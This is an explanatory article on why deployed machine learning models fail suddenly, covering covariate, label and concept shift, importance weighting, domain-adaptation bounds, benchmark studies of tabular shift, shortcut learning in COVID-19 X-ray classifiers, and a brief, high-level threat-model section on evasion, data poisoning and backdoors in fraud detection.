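# Distribution shift and deliberate manipulation as causes of sudden failure in deployed machine learning

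## What a trained model assumes about its data

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To detect stolen cards or tumours, for instance, engineers collect past cases with their correct answers and fit a mathematical function, the model, that reproduces those answers. They then run the model on new cases. A model that did well in testing can work for months and then, within days, start to get many cases wrong. The world may have changed since the engineers collected their examples, somebody may be sending inputs designed to fool the model, or a program upstream may have begun to pass on corrupted data. The errors can look alike from outside, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

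Researchers often study changes in data (distribution shift) separately from deliberate attacks (adversarial machine learning). For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, expressly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

### A card-fraud classifier

A bank's fraud classifier, for example, receives a list of numbers and categories, x, for each card payment and outputs a guess at y, which is 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is genuine. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) divides x into raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, and aggregated features, which the bank computes from the history of the card or the payment terminal, such as the card's usual daily spending. The Belgian records described in *Dataset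 shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (Lucas, Portier et al., 2019) also include the cardholder's age and gender, a code for the type of merchant, and whether the customer typed a PIN or paid contactless.

In the set-up of Lunghi and colleagues, a payment goes through only if both the model and a set of hand-written rules accept it. Investigators check the few payments that seem most suspicious, and their verdicts supply the true labels. Lucas and colleagues put the delay in getting these labels at about a week, so the bank sees each day's purchases immediately but learns only later which were fraudulent.

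### Fitting, testing and the same-distribution assumption

The theory treats the bank's records as a sample from a probability distribution P(x, y), which assigns a probability to every combination of payment and label. Nobody knows P. The engineers have only the sample, say a million labelled payments from the spring. They also choose a loss function ℓ(f(x), y), a number for how bad the output f(x) is when the truth is y. The risk of a model f is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

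R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Since they cannot compute this, engineers work with the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples they have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside f, usually in many small steps, until that average is low. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average loss is then one minus the accuracy, as University of British Columbia's *Setup; ERM* notes. But accuracy is a poor measure for fraud detection. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate and catches no fraud. A bank would probably assign a much higher loss to a missed fraud than to a false alarm.

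A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that the model will do well on new data, because the algorithm selected f for doing well on those examples. A flexible enough model could memorise all million payments. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) explains that the standard statistical results about averages do not hold when engineers evaluate a model on its own training data. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and score the finished model on those. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes this split as the simple trick that the field depends on.

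The trick works because the held-out examples played no part in choosing f. The losses on them are independent draws whose mean is the risk. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, gives

R_P(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R̂(f) is now the average over n held-out examples. With 10,000 held-out payments and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to about 0.012. A test error of 3% then supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true error is below about 4.2%.

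That 4.2% is a fact about P. It carries over to next month's payments only if they are also independent draws from P. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this the IID assumption (for "independently and identically" distributed) and note that most machine learning rests on it. Suppose instead that next month's payments come from another distribution, Q. The risk of the same, untouched model then changes by

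R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all possible pairs. The change is large when Q puts more probability on pairs that the model gets wrong. It can also be zero, or negative, if the new customers happen to be easy cases. A bigger test set shrinks the Hoeffding term and has no effect at all on this difference.

No learning method is safe without some limit on how far the deployment distribution Q can differ from the training distribution P. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case, in which the inputs look exactly as before but every label flips, so that all the cats are now dogs. A model with 3% error would then have 97% error, and nobody could tell from the inputs.

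### Covariate, label and concept shift

To get anywhere, theorists assume that part of the distribution stays fixed. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

For the bank, P(x) is the mix of payments, whatever their label, and P(y | x) is the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent. P(y) is how common fraud is. P(x | y) describes what fraudulent payments look like and, separately, what genuine payments look like.

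Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used only on cartoons, where the pictures look different but the definition of a cat is the same. The bank's data shifts this way in December, when people buy gifts in shops they never otherwise visit, but a payment with given features is no more likely to be a theft than it was in spring.

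In label shift, the converse case, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. During flu season, more patients have flu, but those who have it cough just as flu patients do in summer. A leak of thousands of card numbers can likewise increase the share of transactions that are fraudulent, and this is label shift provided that the new thieves spend the way the old ones did.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between the input and the right answer, and it can happen while P(x) stays the same. The word for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the correct translation of the same phrase depends on where the speaker lives. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example. Concept shift would affect the card classifier if the bank, which used to count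 only theft as fraud, also started to count payments that swindlers talked customers into authorising, because identical payments would then have a different label.

The direction of causation gives some guidance on which assumption to make. Dive into Deep Learning recommends assuming covariate shift when the features x cause the label y, and label shift when y causes x, as a disease causes its symptoms. On that advice, card fraud leans towards label shift, because the thief's purpose shapes what he buys, while loan default leans towards covariate shift, because a borrower's circumstances help to cause it.

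Different kinds of shift can cause the same rise in the fraud rate, so the rise alone is not enough to identify which one has occurred. Suppose 1% of online payments and 0.1% of in-shop payments are fraudulent. If online payments grow from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall fraud rate rises from 0.28% to 0.55%, although each channel is as risky as before. This is covariate shift even though P(y) has changed, because P(y | x) is still the same. A leak of stolen cards could produce the same rise without any change in how honest customers shop, but the chance of fraud within each channel would then increase.

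Real changes need not be purely covariate shift or purely label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of these two assumptions to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, reports criticism that they are insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a broader type of shift in which both occur together. Terminology also varies. González and colleagues found label shift under half a dozen other names, including prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. Fraud researchers often use "concept drift" for any change. For example, *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) applies the term whenever the joint distribution changes by more than a threshold between consecutive time steps.

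### Drift, data faults and manipulation

The factors describe what has changed in the distribution, but not why. Drift is shift that happens over time and that nobody caused in order to mislead the model, as when customers take up a new way of paying or shops close for a holiday. A data fault is a failure in collecting or processing the data. If a payment processor starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, a 3-euro coffee is recorded as 300, and the model flags many ordinary breakfast purchases as fraud. The recorded x has changed, although customers and thieves are behaving as they did before.

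Manipulation is a change that someone makes on purpose to cause errors. Besides the intent, what sets it apart is optimisation against the model. An attacker who starts from an input x with true label y, and who can turn it into any member of some set A(x), looks for

x′ in A(x) that maximises ℓ(f(x′), y).

An attacker chooses inputs based on how the model f will respond. December shoppers do not consider the model when they decide what to buy, so their purchases may be hard for the classifier only by accident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make the model err. An attacker can sometimes find one just by sending attempts and watching the outcome.

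All three causes produce distribution shift in the broad sense, because the pairs that reach the model no longer follow P. But an attack can succeed with very little shift. Fifty crafted payments among a million are 0.005% of the total, so if the loss is between 0 and 1, they can raise the average loss by at most 0.00005, even if all fifty go through.

The literature does not always separate drift from manipulation. Dive into Deep Learning lists spammers who learn to get past a filter among its examples of slowly changing distributions, alongside a shop that keeps recommending Santa hats after Christmas. Lucas and colleagues count changes in both fraudsters' strategies and ordinary shopping as dataset shift. If intent is the test, the spammers belong under manipulation, but fraudsters could belong under either heading. A thief's switch from televisions to gift cards is drift if the reason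 is that gift cards are easier to resell, and manipulation if the reason is that the classifier lets gift cards through, though the payments may be identical in both cases.

Some cases are hard to classify as distribution shift or manipulation even when everyone's motives are known. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants start wearing Oxfords. Those likely to default are hoping for a mistaken approval, which is a mild form of manipulation, but those likely to repay are only trying to get a correct one.

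### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

An attacker with unlimited powers could defeat any system, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that disrupt a system's service to its users from attacks that force wrong predictions of the attacker's choosing, and they treat privacy attacks, which extract information, separately. They also describe a range of attacker knowledge. At one end, white-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data. At the other, black-box attackers know little or nothing and may at most be able to submit inputs and see the results. White-box assumptions are rarely realistic, but they are used to test a system against the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also cover adaptive attackers, who know of the defence and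 choose inputs with it in mind.

What an attacker can do depends most on when he acts. In evasion, he manipulates the inputs to a model already in use, as when a thief picks a payment amount that he expects to pass. In poisoning, he manipulates the data that engineers use to train or retrain the model. A fraud ring might open honest-looking accounts and make harmless payments that resemble its planned thefts, so that the bank labels the pattern genuine and retrains its model on it. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, such as an odd combination of merchant and amount. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a backdoor typically needs to control both the training data, to plant the pattern, and the later inputs, to present it.

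For card fraud, Lunghi and colleagues represent a payment as x = (x_c, x_k, x_u): features the thief controls, such as the amount; features he knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and features he does not know, mainly aggregates of the card's history. He knows in general how such systems work but not the model's current parameters. He can test the model only by attempting a theft, and he has a limited supply of cards, each of which the bank may block. An attacker on an image classifier usually has to make his inputs look innocent to a human, but the thief does not, because investigators see so few of his payments.

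Security researchers normally assume that secrets leak, and earlier work on card fraud supposed that a thief could read a victim's payment history through malware on the victim's device. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this takes too much effort to repeat across many cards. That is a fair reason to ignore such attacks when estimating the volume of ordinary fraud, but a weaker one for a bank worried mainly about a few very rich accounts.

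### Pace, and what counts as a collapse

Changes also differ in timing. An abrupt change replaces the distribution P with Q overnight, as a new loan policy does. In a gradual change, the distribution on day t is a mixture, Pₜ = (1 − αₜ)P + αₜQ, with αₜ rising from 0 to 1. Wear on a traffic camera's lens degrades its images in much this way. In a recurring change, earlier patterns return. In the Belgian payment records, for example, working days, Saturdays, Sundays and school holidays each had their own pattern of buying. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania treat change over time as largely independent of the type of shift, so covariate, label and concept shift can each happen at any pace. The pace does not reliably indicate the cause either, since a new loan policy and a broken data feed both arrive overnight.

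Some change is always under way, and most of it does not matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for ignoring benign shifts, under which performance hardly suffers, and warning only of harmful ones. The definition needs a number. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take the risk R₀ under normal conditions and a tolerance ε, and call a shift harmful once

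R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε,

where R̄ₜ is the average of the daily risks from the first day of use to day t.

An average over the whole period responds slowly to a sudden drop in performance. Suppose the classifier runs normally for 100 days and its risk then jumps by 10 percentage points. With a tolerance ε of 2 points, R̄ₜ first exceeds R₀ + ε on the 26th bad day, and the labels that reveal this arrive a week later. To detect a sudden failure, it is better to compare the average over a short recent window with R₀ + ε.

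An overall figure can also hide a collapse in one group. If groups make up shares αᵢ of all payments and have risks Rᵢ, the overall risk is Σ αᵢRᵢ. Suppose cardholders over eighty make 2% of payments, and the error rate on their payments rises from 5% to 55%. The overall risk rises by only one percentage point, which is within the tolerance, but the classifier now does worse than random guessing on their payments. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists sub-population shift, in which only the shares change. The overall risk may then rise because a group that always had a high error rate has grown. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the application. A bank has to set its own tolerance, perhaps 2 points overall and no more than 5 in any age group or country.

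## How a change in population, base rate or labelling rule lowers accuracy

A deployed model is a fixed function, so it gives the same loan application the same answer in December as in May. Its average loss can still rise, either because the model meets more of the inputs on which it does badly or because the right answers to the same inputs change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates the two contributions. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old relation between inputs and answers, and Z₁(x) its expected loss under the new one. Then

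R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_Q[Z₀] − E_P[Z₀]) + E_Q[Z₁ − Z₀].

The bracket is the effect the new mix of inputs would have if the answers had stayed the same. The last term is the effect of the new answers, averaged over the new mix. Under covariate shift the last term is zero, and under concept shift with unchanged inputs the bracket is zero. Label shift usually affects both, because when fraud becomes rarer, the mix of payments changes and a payment with given features also becomes less likely to be fraudulent.

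### More of the hard cases

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay, and is right for 95% of salaried applicants but only 60% of self-employed ones. At first 90% of applicants are salaried, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. The lender then advertises to freelancers, and the salaried share drops to 50%. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, although the model has not changed and is as accurate on each group as before.

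The 14-point fall equals the share of traffic that moved (40%) times the difference in accuracy between the groups (35 points). The group with lower accuracy is often one that was rare in the training data. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which is about validating credit-risk models, describes covariate shift as a population moving into a region underrepresented in the training data.

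If the lender knows how the mix has changed, it can calculate the fall without waiting for new labels. The tool for this is the importance weight,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new data. Since q(x) = w(x) p(x), the average loss over the new data equals the weighted average over the old:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)].

Each salaried applicant in the old test set gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each self-employed applicant gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracy is 77.5%, as expected. Engineers can also put the weights into the training loss, so that a mistake on a self-employed applicant counts nine times as much as one on a salaried applicant. Weighting the loss helps mainly when the model is too simple to fit both groups at once.

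With dozens of features, counting how often each x occurs is not feasible. A common solution is to pool old and new inputs in equal numbers and train a second classifier to tell which set an input came from. If c(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is new, then the weight w(x) is approximately c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, estimate their weights this way with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

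Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the lender's old test set has 1,000 applicants, the 100 who are self-employed carry half the total weight. By the usual approximation, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average over 360 applicants.

Reweighting fails where the training data contain no examples. If the lender expands into a country from which it has never had an applicant, p(x) is zero there, so the ratio is undefined and there are no old records to weight up. The model will still produce an answer for every applicant, but the old records cannot be used to estimate how good those answers are. If 20% of new applicants come from that country, they can contribute anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points to the overall error rate, and reweighting cannot narrow that range.

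Importance weighting also assumes that P(y | x) has stayed the same, and a data fault can violate this assumption even when nothing has changed in the world. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, showed this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario they sampled more users with low activity. In another they imitated a failed database join by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows. They then tried to estimate, without new labels, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cancellations that are correct with the share of actual cancellations the model catches.

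When activity had really fallen, importance weighting estimated the score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. After the failed join, the error was 0.16 with importance weighting and 0.09 assuming no change. Importance weighting did worse because many users with a recorded activity of zero were still listening, and so were unlikely to cancel, but the weights matched them with earlier users who really had stopped. The fault amounts to concept shift in the recorded data.

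### A rarer or commoner class

A model that detects a disease from blood results might flag 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clear 95% of healthy patients (its specificity). Label shift changes neither rate, because the patients within each class look the same as before.

Suppose doctors first use the model in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 45 of the 900 who are healthy, so 90 of its 135 alarms, or 67%, are right. The health service then offers the model to the general public, of whom 1% are ill. Among 1,000 people, it flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and about 50 of the 990 who are healthy, so only 15% of its alarms are right.

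Overall accuracy meanwhile rises slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0%. It is a weighted average of the two measures,

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity,

where π is the prevalence, the share of people who are ill. Accuracy therefore always lies between the sensitivity and the specificity, and label shift lowers it sharply only when the two are far apart and the class that the model handles worse becomes commoner. A cautious model with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity is 98.5% accurate at a prevalence of 1%, but only 84.3% accurate at 30%. In screening, as in fraud detection, accuracy is a misleading measure, since a doctor who finds that 85% of alarms are false may well start to ignore them.

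If the new class frequencies are known, the correction is simple. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with results x is ill are

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)].

Label shift changes only the first factor, so only that factor needs replacing. Prevalence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so if prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the model's odds must be divided by 11. A patient to whom the model assigns a 50% chance of illness, or odds of 1 to 1, then has odds of 1 to 11, which is a chance of about 8%. Doctors who want to act only on an even chance or better would need an uncorrected score of at least about 92%.

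This requires scores that were accurate as probabilities in the clinic, which is a stronger condition than classifying most patients correctly. It also cannot make ill and healthy patients easier to tell apart. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

When the new prevalence π′ is unknown, engineers can work it out from the share a of people whom the model flags. Since a = π′ × sensitivity + (1 − π′) × (1 − specificity), it follows that

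π′ = (a − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With 5.85% of people flagged, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%, the true prevalence. The estimate needs no new labels, but it depends heavily on the assumption of label shift. If specificity in the general population is 94% instead of 95%, the model flags 6.84% of people and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.2%, more than double the true figure. Such a change is quite likely, because healthy people who go to a specialist clinic may differ from healthy people in general.

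### A new right answer for the same input

A tax office might use a model that sorts expense claims into deductible and non-deductible with 95% accuracy in every category of expense. If parliament then reverses the rule for a category that makes up 20% of claims, the model will still apply the old rule, so in that category it will be right only on the 5% of claims it used to get wrong. Its overall accuracy will fall to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.

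The claims look the same as before, at least until taxpayers react to the law, so no test on unlabelled inputs can detect the change. Such a test computes a number from the incoming inputs and raises an alarm if the number is unusual. Because P(x) is the same before and after the new law, the distribution of that number is also the same, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm only 5% of the time. Monitoring the model's answers or its confidence would not help, because both depend only on x. Importance weighting also fails, since every weight equals 1 and the estimated accuracy remains at 95%. With labels, the problem is easy to detect, because 100 freshly checked claims would contain about 23 errors instead of the expected 5.

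The inputs often change at the same time, which may set off an alarm, but the size of that change does not measure how many correct answers have changed.

Missing features are a less obvious cause of concept shift than new laws. Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing features make concept shift common in tabular data (rows and columns, such as census or bank records). Suppose that, among people with a certain degree and occupation, 80% earn over $50,000 where the local economy is strong and 30% do where it is weak, but the table has no column for the local economy. In a state where 80% of these people live in strong local economies, 70% of them earn over $50,000. In a state where only 20% live in strong local economies, 40% earn that much. The best guess about whether someone with this degree and occupation earns over $50,000 is therefore yes in the first state and no in the second, although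 the relation between degree, occupation, local economy and income is the same in both. If the table included the local economy, this would be covariate shift, so Liu and colleagues suggest that engineers look for the missing variable and collect it.

They fitted one model to data from California and another to data from Puerto Rico, and found that the two models' predictions differed most for graduates in business and educational jobs. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) proposes a related method that traces the loss of performance to a small number of features and needs only a few examples from the new population.

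Under covariate shift, one sufficiently good model can serve both the old and the new population. Under concept shift, the right answer for the same x can differ between the two populations, and a model without the missing variable then cannot be right about that x in both.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The examples so far assume that somebody knows what has changed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), proved a bound that covers shifts of any type. Take a class H of possible models, for example all decision trees of a certain size, and let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be the error rates of a model h on the old and new distributions. For every h in H,

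ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term on the right, the source error, is the error rate on the old distribution, which ordinary testing estimates. The second, the divergence, measures how far the inputs have moved in ways that change how often models in H disagree. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in H, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. (The original paper defines the divergence as twice this amount and halves it in the bound.) The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest value of ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*) that any single model h* in H can achieve.

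On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. The rate of disagreement under Q exceeds the rate under P by at most d(P, Q). Under P, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*) of the time. Combining these facts proves the bound.

For the tax office, the source error is 5% and the divergence is zero. Any model must misjudge each claim in the reversed category either before or after the new law, so λ is at least 20%. It is exactly 20% if some model in H classifies every other claim correctly both before and after the law. The bound is then 25%, close to the actual error of 23%.

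For the lender, whose source error is 8.5%, the bound is much looser. Suppose some model in H predicts every applicant correctly, so that λ = 0, and two models in H disagree on exactly the self-employed applicants. The divergence is then at least 40 points, because the self-employed share of traffic has risen by that much. If it is exactly 40, the bound is 8.5% + 40% = 48.5%, while the actual error is 22.5%. A second model with an error rate of 8.5% in both groups would have the same bound and lose no accuracy, so a high bound is compatible with a collapse in accuracy but does not imply that one will occur.

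It is also not much use for warning that accuracy has fallen. Estimating λ requires labels from the new distribution, and an engineer who has those can measure the model's error directly. Without them, the engineer has to assume a value for λ, and assuming a small one amounts to assuming that concept shift is mild.

The theorem is more helpful for understanding what a few new labels can achieve. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) restate a version of it in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* for a model trained on a mixture of old and new examples, where the new examples receive a total weight α in the training loss. Both shift terms carry a factor of (1 − α), so putting more weight on the new data shrinks them, but it also increases the term for sampling noise. Their experiments use 20,000 old examples and 32 new ones. With those numbers, giving the new examples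 half the weight makes the noise term about 12.5 times as large as it would be with equal weight on every example.

Zeng and colleagues identify the divergence with covariate shift and λ with concept shift. This shorthand is reasonable, but λ can be large without any shift if H contains no good model or the labels are partly random. They also acknowledge that the noise term can be too large to be useful for neural networks.

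### Which type of shift is commonest in real tables

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift, a collection of test cases, to measure how much of the accuracy loss in real data comes from each kind of change. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on another, using five datasets from US census, traffic and taxi records.

P(y | x) in the old and new data can be compared only for inputs that occur in both. To separate the two sources, they therefore used a method by Cai and colleagues that constructs a shared distribution, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both datasets have plenty of examples. Concept shift is the part of the performance drop that comes from replacing the old P(y | x) with the new one on this shared distribution. The rest, which comes from moving between the shared distribution and each of the two datasets,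 counts as covariate shift.

Their introduction attributes the drop mainly to concept shift in 80% of 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 points of accuracy. The body of the paper gives 87.2% for what seems to be the same quantity, and adds that in 70.2% of pairs concept shift accounted for over 60% of the drop. Liu and colleagues give details for seven pairs:

| Task | Trained on → used on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
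|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income (artificial shift) | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

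Covariate shift can lower accuracy considerably even where it causes the smaller part of the drop. From California to Oregon, it accounts for 40% of the drop, or more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues constructed the case in the last row by resampling Californians by age, because covariate shift dominated so few of the natural pairs.

Zeng and colleagues later examined 7,650 pairs of US states across three census tasks and again found mainly concept shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) expands WhyShift to eight datasets and 172 pairs and reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. The research teams overlap and much of the data comes from the same census, so these studies are not independent confirmations.

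Almost all these pairs also compare different places, whereas a model used in one place is exposed to changes over time. The table's only natural comparison over time has the smallest drop of the six natural pairs, and covariate shift caused most of it. One pair can't settle the question, but it is a reason to be careful about concluding that concept shift is the usual cause when a deployed model gets worse. The finding also may not extend to images, where Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer. People label a picture by looking at it, so the input contains most of what determines the label.

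Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 tasks on which well-tuned models lose accuracy under shift. The losses range from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.49 points for predicting pupils' answers at new schools. Across tasks and models, the size of the loss had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in class frequencies, and no clear relation to the paper's measures of covariate or concept shift. This result seems at first to contradict WhyShift.

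The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Gardner and colleagues measure any change in P(y), which they note is looser than the usual meaning of label shift. Concept shift can also change P(y). In the income example, 70% of a group earn over $50,000 in one state and 40% do in another, so both P(y) and P(y | x) differ between the states. Liu and colleagues never count label shift separately, so their analysis divides its effects between the other two types. The two studies also chose their cases differently. Gardner and colleagues often split people by a characteristic closely tied to the label, which almost guarantees a change in the class frequencies. For example, they separated borrowers by an outside estimate of their credit risk.

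In TableShift, methods meant to protect against label shift did not close the gaps between accuracy on old and new data, and they often lowered both. Gardner and colleagues gave these methods no information about the new population, so the result is not evidence against the correction for known class frequencies.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared XGBoost with TabPFN v2, a neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables, on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. Both models were more accurate on the datasets with covariate shift than on those with concept shift. This fits the view that concept shift is more damaging, but the two groups contain different tasks, and some of the concept-shift tasks may simply be harder.

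Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pre-trained models on three TableShift tasks. They reported that ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. ROC-AUC does not depend on how common each class is, so pure label shift cannot change it. Loza and colleagues classify the home-loan task as label shift, but if the models really did worse on it by this measure, the borrowers within each class must have changed as well.

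The choice of measure may also explain why the two studies report such different drops in performance on the home-loan task. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 22.58 points, far more than any loss of ROC-AUC that Loza and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the figures are compatible with models that still rank borrowers nearly as well as before and apply a threshold unsuited to the new default rate.

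## Why models that tested well can fail suddenly

The lender could have predicted its 14-point loss of accuracy from the old test results for salaried and self-employed applicants. But a model can also lose most of its accuracy on kinds of input it used to handle well, and the old test results can't predict that loss.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose engineers want a model that tells ill patients from healthy ones on chest X-rays, and half the patients are ill. A printed marker in the corner of the film matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, because most of the ill patients came from one hospital with its own style of marker. A faint shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis 80% of the time.

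A model that relies on the marker scores 95% in testing. In a new hospital, where the style of marker has nothing to do with illness, it scores 50%, no better than chance. In a hospital where healthy patients usually have the marker that went with illness in testing, it scores 5%. A model that relies on the shadow scores 80% in all three settings, but the engineers would have rejected it because it scored 15 points lower on their test.

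A model with access to both features can still fail as badly as one that uses only the marker. Suppose the two features make their errors independently. The marker then gives odds of 19 to 1 (95 to 5) for the diagnosis it indicates, and the shadow gives odds of 4 to 1. When they disagree, the combined odds are 19/4, or 4.75 to 1, in favour of the marker's diagnosis, so the most accurate model always predicts the diagnosis the marker indicates. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as if it ignored the shadow, and it still falls to 50% and 5% in the other two hospitals.

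In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system using 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering of the markers for the patient's left and right side, therefore predicted the label perfectly. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

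A drop like this could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler networks had the same gap. The label might also have differed in meaning, which would be concept shift. Papers tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests on patients whose lungs could look normal. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

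The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. This raised the network's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them for the positive image by 5.63, dividing the odds by nearly 300. At most a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size changed the output as much. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker could decide a case but not how often one did.

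Testing in a second hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on it will pass the external test. They conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of disease. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence about the half of its performance lost in external testing, because it mainly concerns which cues the network could have used, rather than which it did use.

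*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays using classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three comes from the Valencian project that also supplied DeGrave and colleagues with positive images. They combined those images with negative ones from an older collection, and a network trained on the combined set also failed on outside data. The problem was probably the pairing of the two sources rather than the quality of either one.

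*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. In the example above, a million more X-rays from the same hospitals would still have a marker that is right 95% of the time.

### Equal test scores, different models

In that example, the shortcut was selected because it scored better. Often several very different models score equally well, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good results on held-out data. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training.

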